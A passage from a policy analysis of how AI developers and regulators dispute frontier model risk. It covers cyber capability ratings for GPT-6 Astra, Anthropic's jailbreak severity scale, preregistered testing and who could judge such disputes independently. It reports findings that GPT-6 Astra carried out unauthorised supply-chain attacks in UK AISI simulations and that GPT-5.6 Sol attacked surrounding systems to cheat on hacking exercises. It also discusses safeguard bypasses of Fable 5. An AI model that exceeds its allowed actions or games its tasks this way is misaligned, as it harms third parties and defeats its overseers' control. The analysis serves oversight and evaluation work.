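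Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that, even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. The criticism is fair because a company that waits to explain its rule until it needs the explanation can choose the reading that suits its product.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not use that law to take the question to court. The penalties could total millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

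Nobody in this dispute had to show how much GPT-5.3-Codex added to the risk that other models already posed. The framework ties these safeguards to what a model can do, so pointing to a rival's coding model would not have answered the complaint. OpenAI's published defence did not rely on the framework's competitor clause.

### GPT-6 Astra: agreement about a dangerous capability

OpenAI and UK AISI reached the same conclusion about the hacking abilities of two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI acted first, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September it had concluded that GPT-6 Astra was at that level, the first model it had placed there.

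OpenAI's framework gives two ways for a model to count as Critical:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity and without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish when given only a general goal.

The evidence from OpenAI bears mostly on the first condition. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another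 that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

UK AISI's test bears more on the second condition. The institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had contained a deliberate weak path for the model to find. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute explained that this one had stronger security and no planted route. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

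| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its test networks before. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

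The two could agree partly because the question didn't require a baseline. OpenAI had defined Critical by what a model can do, so nobody had to decide whether Mythos or a Chinese open-weight model counted as already available. The definition was also public before UK AISI ran its test.

They also didn't disagree about safeguards, the main point of contention over Fable 5, because UK AISI tested the models with cyber safeguards switched off.

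The results were also unusually clear. If a model succeeds in 12 out of 12 independent runs, its true success rate on that network is above about 78%, at 95% confidence:

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

Sol failed every time, so the test was hard enough to distinguish between the models. In the Fable 5 dispute, by contrast, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could do the task at issue.

It also helped that OpenAI claimed its model was dangerous, since danger is easier to demonstrate than safety. If OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra below Critical, UK AISI's result would have contradicted the company. The two would have agreed if OpenAI had claimed that a model was safe and UK AISI had then failed to break into the network with it, but the evidence would have been much weaker.

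Finally, little depended on the agreement. UK AISI is a research organisation and wasn't deciding whether OpenAI could sell the two models, which were already on the market when it published. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI had judged that they did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI planned to give access for advanced security work only to a small group of testers at first, and then to more defenders.

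A regulator could accept the rating and still object to the release. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, but the other 8.5% got past the model itself. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 20 would have an 83% chance of getting at least one past it. Classifiers and account monitoring are supposed to catch users who keep trying. UK AISI's December result doesn't show whether they would, because the institute had turned the cyber safeguards off.

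Unlike a real network, the test network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Twelve successes on one network are weak evidence about the "many" systems in OpenAI's first condition. The results support the rating well, especially alongside OpenAI's own tests, but they don't give the probability of a successful attack on a particular company.

They are also only a partial measure of marginal risk. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke in on every run they finished, so the newer model added nothing if judged by success alone, but its runs cost much less. At the median prices, $10,000 would pay for about 23 runs with GPT-6 Astra and 59 with GPT-6.2 Astra. A regulator who looked only at whether a model could complete the task would miss this difference.

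OpenAI and UK AISI obtained conflicting results on how GPT-6 Astra behaves when nobody asks it to do harm. OpenAI had tested whether models given very hard hacking exercises would cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests that simulated the exercise, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol. Those attacks included attempts to compromise outside software that others rely on.

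Both findings may be correct, because the tests were different. OpenAI built traps around tasks from one hacking benchmark, whereas UK AISI used other AI models to simulate whole scenarios. A model could learn to avoid one kind of forbidden shortcut and still take another. For the hacking rating, both organisations could work from OpenAI's written definition, but to compare their results on behaviour, they would first have to agree on which situations to test and what counts as an unauthorised attack.

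The table sorts the four cases by the five points on which developers and authorities tend to disagree.

| Point of disagreement | GPT-5.6 | Open-weight models | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Unstated; Mythos Preview was a likely reference | Disputed: do closed models with safeguards count? | Played no part | Unnecessary for the rating |
| What the evidence shows | Officials published no reading | Inconclusive in 2024 | Disputed: did proxy tests rule out autonomy? | Agreement on hacking ability, conflicting results on behaviour |
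| How tests carry over to real harm | OpenAI accepted that benchmarks miss some uses | Depends on who can run the largest models | Played no part | Uncertain, since the network had no active defenders |
| Credit for safeguards | Under test during the preview | Little, since users can remove them | Disputed: did the framework require more of them? | Left out, since UK AISI switched them off |
| Acceptable risk | Disputed: who controls access before testing ends? | Disputed: should publication stay free while evidence is thin? | OpenAI's own framework set the limit | UK AISI made no decision on release |

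## Can both sides agree on the test in advance?

OpenAI and UK AISI agreed about GPT-6 Astra partly because OpenAI had published its definition of "Critical" before UK AISI ran its test. The two sides in the dispute over Fable 5 had no shared definition of a serious safeguard bypass. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that developers and governments can describe a bypass in the same terms.

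### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The draft, which Anthropic published in early July 2026, rates a bypass from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). It borrows the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Each bypass gets a score on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good answers.
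- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily attackers can get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

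The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum gives a provisional level, and assessors may use their judgement to raise it but not to lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output (such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software), a weakness that will take a long time to fix, or evidence that the bypass is materially more dangerous when combined with other known ones.

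Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding scores works like multiplying risks. If each point tripled the danger, a bypass with 2 points on one axis and 1 on another would be 3² × 3¹ = 27 times as dangerous as one with no points. But a score of zero only multiplies the danger by 3⁰ = 1, so the sum alone can't show that a bypass adds no danger, and the first rule covers that case.

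It also makes the difference between 0 and 1 on capability gain extremely important. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, and a well-known trick gets the full 12 points on the other three. It scores 13 out of 16 if its capability gain is 1, but is merely informational if the gain is 0. A developer and a regulator would therefore have good reason to argue about whether a tiny gain counts.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

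Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used piece of logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic's draft describes a hypothetical case in which someone bypasses a model's safeguards and gets it to find this flaw. In two versions, this happens in December 2021, when the draft assumes no other tool or model could find it, so the bypass is severe. In the third, the model does the same thing today, but the baseline has moved because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore zero and the level is CJS-0.

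Log4Shell is an easy case because ordinary scanners can find it, so the score would be zero even against a pre-AI baseline. Suppose instead that three AI models on the market can find a new flaw but no scanner can. A bypass that lets a fourth model find it would score high against a pre-AI baseline and zero against a post-AI one. Anthropic's argument about Fable 5 was closer to this second case.

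Anthropic's first description of the scale, reproduced in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, listed "other, weaker AI models" among existing tools. The July draft mentions scanners, other security software and "comparable publicly deployed resources". AI models presumably still count, since the draft also says Fable 5's safeguards should block it from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. But the draft should state directly that they count, because the scale is meant to prevent arguments about the baseline.

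### Scoring the June findings

Neither side has published a score for the bypass that led to the export controls. The table is an illustration based on each side's description of the bypass and some details from Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's paper.

| Axis | Anthropic's description | Officials' description |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, since other models did the same | At or near 4, since it unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities |
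| Breadth | Low; a narrow technique | High; it opened a wide range of abilities |
| Ease of weaponisation | Fairly low; several manual steps | Not stated |
| Discoverability | Low; reported confidentially | Low to medium; several companies reportedly found a bypass |
| Result | CJS-0 | Far above CJS-0 |

The main disagreement is about capability gain. If Anthropic is right about it, the other three rows don't matter. The two sides also disagree about breadth, but that affects the result only if there is some gain.

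The scale would have made this disagreement easier to test. Officials could have refuted a score of zero with one task that attackers could complete using the bypass but not with GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 or any other available tool. Because the scale rates one technique at a time, they would also have had to say whether they meant Amazon's bypass or a more serious one that the NSA or another company had found. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes the administration as stressing that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The source's credibility is a reason to investigate a bypass, but it would not raise the bypass's score.

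Anthropic would also have needed to publish success rates, because reliability affects capability gain under the draft's standard. If Fable 5 succeeded every time and the other models produced mostly false leads, the gain would probably not be zero.

### Objections to the scale

Developers wrote the scale that would rate failures in their own products. An article in Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own system for scoring vulnerabilities. Its author, a founding member of a similar project at the security non-profit OWASP, would prefer the work to merge with that project. Anthropic's draft doesn't say who assigns the scores or who may raise a level. Researchers can report a bypass of Fable 5 through the platform HackerOne, but Anthropic reviews the reports.

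That reporting programme is still more open than most. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may report the same bypass to other developers. They can publish their findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But it doesn't pay researchers and covers only cyber bypasses, and most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

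In Anthropic's defence, a published scale lets outsiders score the same bypass and compare results, and the company has asked academics, civil society and governments for criticism. The rule against lowering a level also limits what the company can do with a result it dislikes, but it offers little protection if the company initially scores capability gain at zero.

The post-AI baseline is a more fundamental problem. If two models are equivalent, a bypass of either one's safeguards can score zero marginal risk when compared with the other model. The draft should at least specify whether an ability counts as available when the other model's safeguards normally block it. Otherwise, if one technique gets past several companies' safeguards, each company could cite the others' failures to show that its own failure added no risk.

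Anthropic replies that the scale has to guide the response to a single bypass, and that a moving baseline suits that purpose. It also argues that defenders generally gain more than attackers from responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities. Testers could also track the total risk by scoring each bypass a second time against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023.

The scale also rates what testers have demonstrated, while the officials in June were worried about what an attacker might do next. According to CNAS, Fable 5's model card reports that UK AISI took hours to develop a bypass for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks, in which the model acts as an agent. Because a narrow bypass can be extended like this, a score from the first day could have been too low by the end of the week.

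Judgement can correct for some of this. The reasons for raising a level include weaknesses that a developer can't fix soon, and the list is open-ended, so an official could argue that a bypass revealed a deeper problem. But the draft doesn't make clear whether anyone may raise the level of a bypass whose scoring stopped at zero. A sensible revision would allow it and require every score to include how long testers had tried to extend the technique, because finding no wider effect after three hours means much less than finding none after three weeks.

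Security experts have learned from CVSS that severity alone is a poor guide to action. Resilient Cyber points out that CVSS doesn't show whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a method that considers more context. Context matters for AI models too, since a bypass in a customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same bypass in an agent that controls a company's servers. A law that automatically banned every model with a CJS-3 bypass would treat both cases the same.

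### Other scales since June

CNAS had proposed a different assessment while Fable 5 was still offline. CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported bypass, try variants, test them on other companies' models and rate the result on four axes. Two of these, universality and diffusion, roughly match breadth and discoverability. A third, depth, is whether the bypass works in one exchange, a long conversation or extended work as an agent. The fourth, "unlocks", rates what the bypass makes possible, from capabilities that are harmless or already available to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach.

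This proposal puts the government in charge but keeps the comparison with existing tools. It has no rule that ends the assessment when a bypass adds nothing beyond those tools, so officials could still consider how deep and universal the bypass was. The response depends on the severity, and ranges from repairing the bypass to checking users' identities or ending public access.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*), which closely resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. The Forum could bring more companies to use one scale, but its involvement doesn't answer the objection that developers are writing the rules. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*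 (2025) had already called the baseline an open question that might benefit from common practice across the industry.

A proposal from the same month, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have US government agencies and national laboratories set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. It is based on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Both systems are essentially absolute, since a virus doesn't move to a lower biosafety level because another laboratory already has it. No government appears to have publicly adopted any of these scales for AI.

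### Registering the test first

Even with a scale, people can choose which evidence to score. To prevent this, a developer and a regulator can register the baseline, task and threshold before testing.

Suppose a company can choose afterwards between two baselines, three tasks and two thresholds, which gives 12 versions of the test. If each has a 5% chance of favouring the company by luck, and the versions are independent, the chance that at least one does is

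1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

In practice the versions overlap, so the figure would be below 46% but still well above 5%. A regulator who can choose among the versions has the same advantage.

Medicine offers some evidence that registration matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials on cardiovascular disease funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, after registration had become standard. Other changes, such as better care for control groups, may explain part of the fall.

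For a model like Fable 5, a registration might name GPT-5.5 and the best open-weight model as the baseline, with their normal safeguards on. The task could be to find 200 unpublished software flaws, with five attempts at each, and the threshold could be a success rate 10 percentage points above the baseline. The registration should also specify what happens if the result is inconclusive. For example, access might be limited to known defenders until there is a better test.

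Agreeing in advance helps less if the developer has already run the test privately, because it then knows which baseline and threshold will suit it. The regulator could prevent this by choosing the tasks itself, but if it published them, developers could train on them. It could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tasks and threshold, a short code that doesn't reveal them but lets people check later that nobody has changed them. This could work even for a classified test, if officials eventually showed the original to someone who could check it against the fingerprint.

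Under US drug law, a company can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to agree to a trial's design before the trial begins. The FDA can normally go back on the agreement only if a substantial scientific issue emerges after testing has started.

Amarin, a drug company, lost such an agreement in 2013. Its purified fish-oil drug had met the trial's target for lowering triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, but the FDA withdrew the agreement because other trials had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks. Five years later, a larger trial found that the drug reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a quarter.

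The agreed measure turned out to be less informative than both sides had thought, though neither had acted absurdly. This could happen much faster in AI, where a new open-weight model can change the baseline after the test is registered but before the results are in. An agreement should therefore have an expiry date and list the events that would reopen it, such as the release of a stronger open-weight model.

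### Testing together

Developers usually know best how to get the most out of their models, while governments may have classified information about attackers. If staff from both run a test together, neither side has to rely on the other's summary. They can look at every attempt, including failures, and repeat any that seem suspicious. In June, a joint test would have given Anthropic and the officials one set of results.

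Government testing is voluntary under the US order of June 2026, but Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that it should be mandatory before the most advanced models are released. Microsoft helped draft Anthropic's scale, so at least one company that worked on the scale doesn't think companies should do all the testing themselves.

Both sides can see the same results and still reach different conclusions. After specialists from both sides had examined Fable 5 together, Anthropic and a US official gave different accounts of what CAISI thought of the safeguards. A joint written statement could have shown whether these accounts conflicted. English civil courts can order opposing experts to meet and write down where they agree, where they disagree and why. Government and company testers could do the same before either side speaks to the press.

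### Designing one study with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study or analysis together, often with a neutral arbiter. They decide beforehand what would count as evidence for each position and publish the result jointly.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who promoted the method, used it to resolve a dispute about income and happiness. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Their 2023 paper, *Income and emotional well-being*, found that happiness kept rising with income for most people, but levelled off at about $100,000 for the unhappiest fifth or so. The 2010 questions were good at detecting unhappiness but couldn't distinguish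 happy people from very happy ones, so the 2010 study had picked up only the levelling off.

A collaboration on AI risk was much less successful at changing minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

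The participants identified the events before 2030 that would be most likely to change their minds. One of the best was a finding by independent testers that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' own forecasts implied that learning whether testers had found this would, on average, close only about one point of the roughly 20-point gap between the two groups. The groups were much closer on the chance that AI would seriously harm humanity within a thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%, so part of their disagreement was about timing.

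Kahneman and Killingsworth could settle their dispute because they both accepted existing data that contained the answer. Whether Fable 5's bypass gave attackers more help than GPT-5.5 did is a similar question. Anthropic could have chosen the models to compare and the government the tasks, and each could have stated in advance what result would change its position. How much risk a complete failure of the safeguards would pose is more like the forecasters' question, because any test available now would settle only a small part of it.

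The academics also had less to lose than a developer facing a shutdown or an official who might be blamed for an attack. A company may refuse to name any result that would justify withdrawing its model, and an agency may be unable to promise in advance how it will use its legal powers. The two sides could start by testing a model that is already on the market and neither wants to withdraw, then use the same test design for the next release.

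## Who can judge a dispute independently?

Anthropic and the US government ended their dispute over Fable 5 by negotiating, and no outside party ruled on who was right. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed at the time that the United States had shown it could stop a frontier model, but had no clear answer on who should make that decision or what evidence should trigger it.

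Anyone who is to judge such a dispute needs five things:

- Access to the model, the test results and any secret evidence. If the dispute is about marginal risk, the judge also needs the rival models in the baseline, with their safeguards on and off.
- Enough technical skill to notice when a test is too easy, or when someone could extend a narrow bypass into a broad one.
- Independence from the developer and from the authority that wants the restriction.
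- Speed. Fable 5 was offline for 18 days, and the limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13. A ruling that took a year would concern a baseline that no longer existed.
- The power to bind both sides, since the loser could otherwise ignore the ruling.

A judge's independence is hard to combine with access to evidence and the power to bind a developer. Developers control access to their models and governments control access to intelligence about attackers, so a judge who depends on either has a reason not to displease them. Most bodies that can bind a developer belong to governments, and a government is usually a party to the dispute.

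### Government testers

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, is well placed to compare models. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and it had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. It could therefore run the same tasks on five developers' models before release, whereas Anthropic's comparison in June covered only its own models and those already on the market. CAISI can also work fairly quickly, as it did with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. But its budget is only $10 million a year, so a single laboratory trial like the $1.9 million study of novices would use almost a fifth of it.

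CAISI's independence is the bigger problem. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, two former government officials describe a recent request that CAISI's officials report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. The evidence for the arrangement is limited, because both former officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

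Other signs of weakness are better documented. The Commerce Department confirmed in July that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had resigned about three months after his appointment, Axios reported. The head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in June that officials had also told CAISI to pause publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the president's new executive order. The pause was still in force in November. Without published reports, a developer's rivals, outside scientists and Congress can't check whether a finding changed before it reached the public.

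Even a well-funded CAISI with a permanent director could not have been a neutral judge of the Fable 5 dispute, because it belongs to the department that imposed the export controls. It would have had to contradict its own Secretary to find that the model added no risk.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by the non-profit MITRE. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money, and they already have secure facilities and technical staff. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres would provide a second opinion on the NSA's classified tests, but they would not be very independent of the government, because the Defense Department would designate the assessors and already sponsors several of the centres. The department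 was also one of the agencies that had to approve Fable 5's return.

UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget, according to the Associated Press, which would put it at roughly $80 million a year. The institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world since November 2023. It publishes results that developers may not like, such as its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. It has no power over the companies, and as part of the British government it has no direct stake in a dispute between an American company and American officials.

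US officials can affect which models UK AISI can test, and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their newest models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out", because the companies are American. Kelly adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

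The request concerned the order of testing and didn't end UK AISI's access to American models. The institute published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra in December. But the order can affect whether an outside opinion exists when people need one. Before Fable 5's launch, UK AISI had measured how long its testers needed to get past the model's safeguards. This gave both sides direct evidence, from an organisation neither controlled, of how likely attackers were to break through. If US agencies had tested the model first and UK AISI had started only after the release, it would have had three days before the government acted.

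### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has tried to separate expert judgement from the authority that enforces the rules. The AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, and the Commission's rules allow up to 60 members. Members must be independent of AI providers, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publicly declare their interests.

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then evaluate the model, and if it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

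On paper, the panel is more independent than CAISI or UK AISI. But it can only ask the Commission to demand documents from a company, and the Commission decides whether to act on the panel's alerts. The experts also have other jobs, so they are unlikely to complete a thorough assessment within a few days.

The panel can warn the Commission about a danger it has overlooked, but a developer can't ask the panel to rule that the Commission has exaggerated one. A developer with that complaint would have to go to the EU's courts, which usually take more than a year. The Act also doesn't specify a baseline for a "concrete, identifiable risk", so the panel would have to decide whether a model that is only as dangerous as its rivals poses one.

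### Private evaluators and auditors

Much outside testing of AI models is private. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes three kinds: independent tests in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, reviews of OpenAI's methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on tasks from their work. A review of methods can show that OpenAI's reasoning is sound, but it can't reveal a capability that OpenAI's tests missed.

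Outside evaluators' access to AI models varies a great deal. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get limited access, information and time. The EU Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders can't reliably tell whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

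In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company and see information that it doesn't publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let METR publish without their approval. This is probably the best access any private evaluator has had to several competing developers at once. Even so, METR left some supporting context out of the report without marking each omission. The paper recommends publishing detailed reports at least every quarter and guaranteeing that developers can't block findings. It also discusses exit clauses, which let a developer withdraw before publication. Such clauses would persuade more companies to take part, but the companies with the worst results would be the most likely to withdraw.

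A developer that can choose its auditor has a similar advantage. Suppose a competent auditor detects a certain dangerous weakness 80% of the time. A developer that hires one auditor has a 20% chance of an undeserved clean report. If it can quietly hire three and publish only the report it likes best, and the auditors' mistakes are independent, the chance rises to

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Auditors can also become too lenient without any secret hiring. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, so that the companies will want to keep working with them (Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026)). Changing who pays the auditors would not remove this pressure, because it comes from their need for access.

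*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a writer from the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, whatever they claim, and that their work moves the burden of proof away from the companies. Saurous's testimony gives some support to the first charge. Whether the second is right depends on the law. The burden moves to the evaluator if a developer may release anything the evaluator hasn't shown to be dangerous, but it stays with the developer if the developer must pass an evaluation before release.

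In September 2026 Governor Newsom of California signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI models for risk, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The same month he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) and convened four experts to propose stronger laws. They included Alondra Nelson, who had run the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies regulation and AI alignment.

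Their recommendations came out on 18 November. The state would license verification organisations, and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or skill. It would also consider assigning evaluations itself, so that companies no longer chose who examined them. Anthropic had suggested in October that companies pay into a state-run fund instead of paying auditors directly. Assignment deals with more of the problem, because an auditor paid from a fund still has a reason to please the company if the company can ask for someone else next time.

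*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company and the body that oversees the verifiers get the full report, including confidential parts. Business customers would get the findings relevant to their own use, and anonymized insights from many evaluations would circulate. This protects trade secrets, but only the oversight body could test a claim about marginal risk, because nobody else would have full reports on both a model and its rivals. That body would need the skill to compare them and a duty to do so when a developer relied on such a claim.

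### What happens after an evaluator finds a danger

Private evaluators and government institutes mostly can't make anyone act on their findings. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence that companies act anyway. They identified 1,120 separate findings in 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were adverse results about a named model or developer that could be a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks.

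The researchers then applied stricter criteria for significant risk, which 179 findings met. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company documented and credited to the finding.

That definition is demanding, so the result doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of the findings. A company might fix a weakness without announcing it, perhaps to avoid drawing attackers' attention, or might already have been working on the fix. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the other 154 findings, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. Outsiders can't tell whether the true figure is 14%, 57% or higher. An evaluator who never learns what the company did about a reported danger can't say whether it remains.

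The researchers found that governments did little more, with policymakers taking up 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case. They recommend borrowing from the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where regulators have formal ways to get access, require a response, check the repair and follow up. Even a duty to reply in writing would help in a dispute about marginal risk. A company that thinks a finding is unimportant because rival models do the same would have to say so, name the models and give the evidence.

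### Courts

Courts can bind both sides, and judges are more independent of the parties than any of the testers. Courts can also order a company to hand over documents and can examine secrets in closed hearings. But judges lack technical skill, so they depend on expert witnesses, whom the parties usually choose. American federal judges can appoint their own experts but seldom do.

In a letter to Governor Newsom dated 15 October, Anthropic proposed dividing the work among outside evaluators, California's attorney general and the courts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block*). The evaluators would send their findings to the attorney general, who could ask a court for a pause on finding a "near-term risk of catastrophic harm". A judge could then bar the company from releasing the model, using it internally or developing it further. In its own recommendations,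 sent on 20 October, OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors working inside companies, but not court orders to block risky models.

Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators would contribute access and skill, and the court would contribute independence and power. The attorney general would decide which cases reach the court. This would keep out weak cases, but it would let an elected politician control which dangers a judge hears about. The plan is also in Anthropic's interest, since the company lost 18 days of sales to an order that no judge had reviewed.

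The phrase "near-term risk of catastrophic harm" leaves the baseline open, since it could mean the whole danger or only what the model adds. If a rival had a similar model, a developer in court would argue that only the added risk counts. The legislature could settle this by referring to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which doesn't count information from other AI models as already public. Otherwise, the first judge to hear such a case would have to decide the question under pressure.

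Several federal proposals differ over who has to go to court. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated resembles the proposal in its letter, but gives the Commerce Department the attorney general's role. Rozen (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* that a bipartisan group of senators was discussing a different approach in September, in which the government could block a model and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. A model stays available if the government must first persuade a judge to block it, but stays blocked while a company challenges a government decision. Congress had not moved forward on the Senate proposal by late October. In the House, the "AI Kill Switch Act", proposed in July, would let officials order the shutdown of models that endanger human life or the economy.

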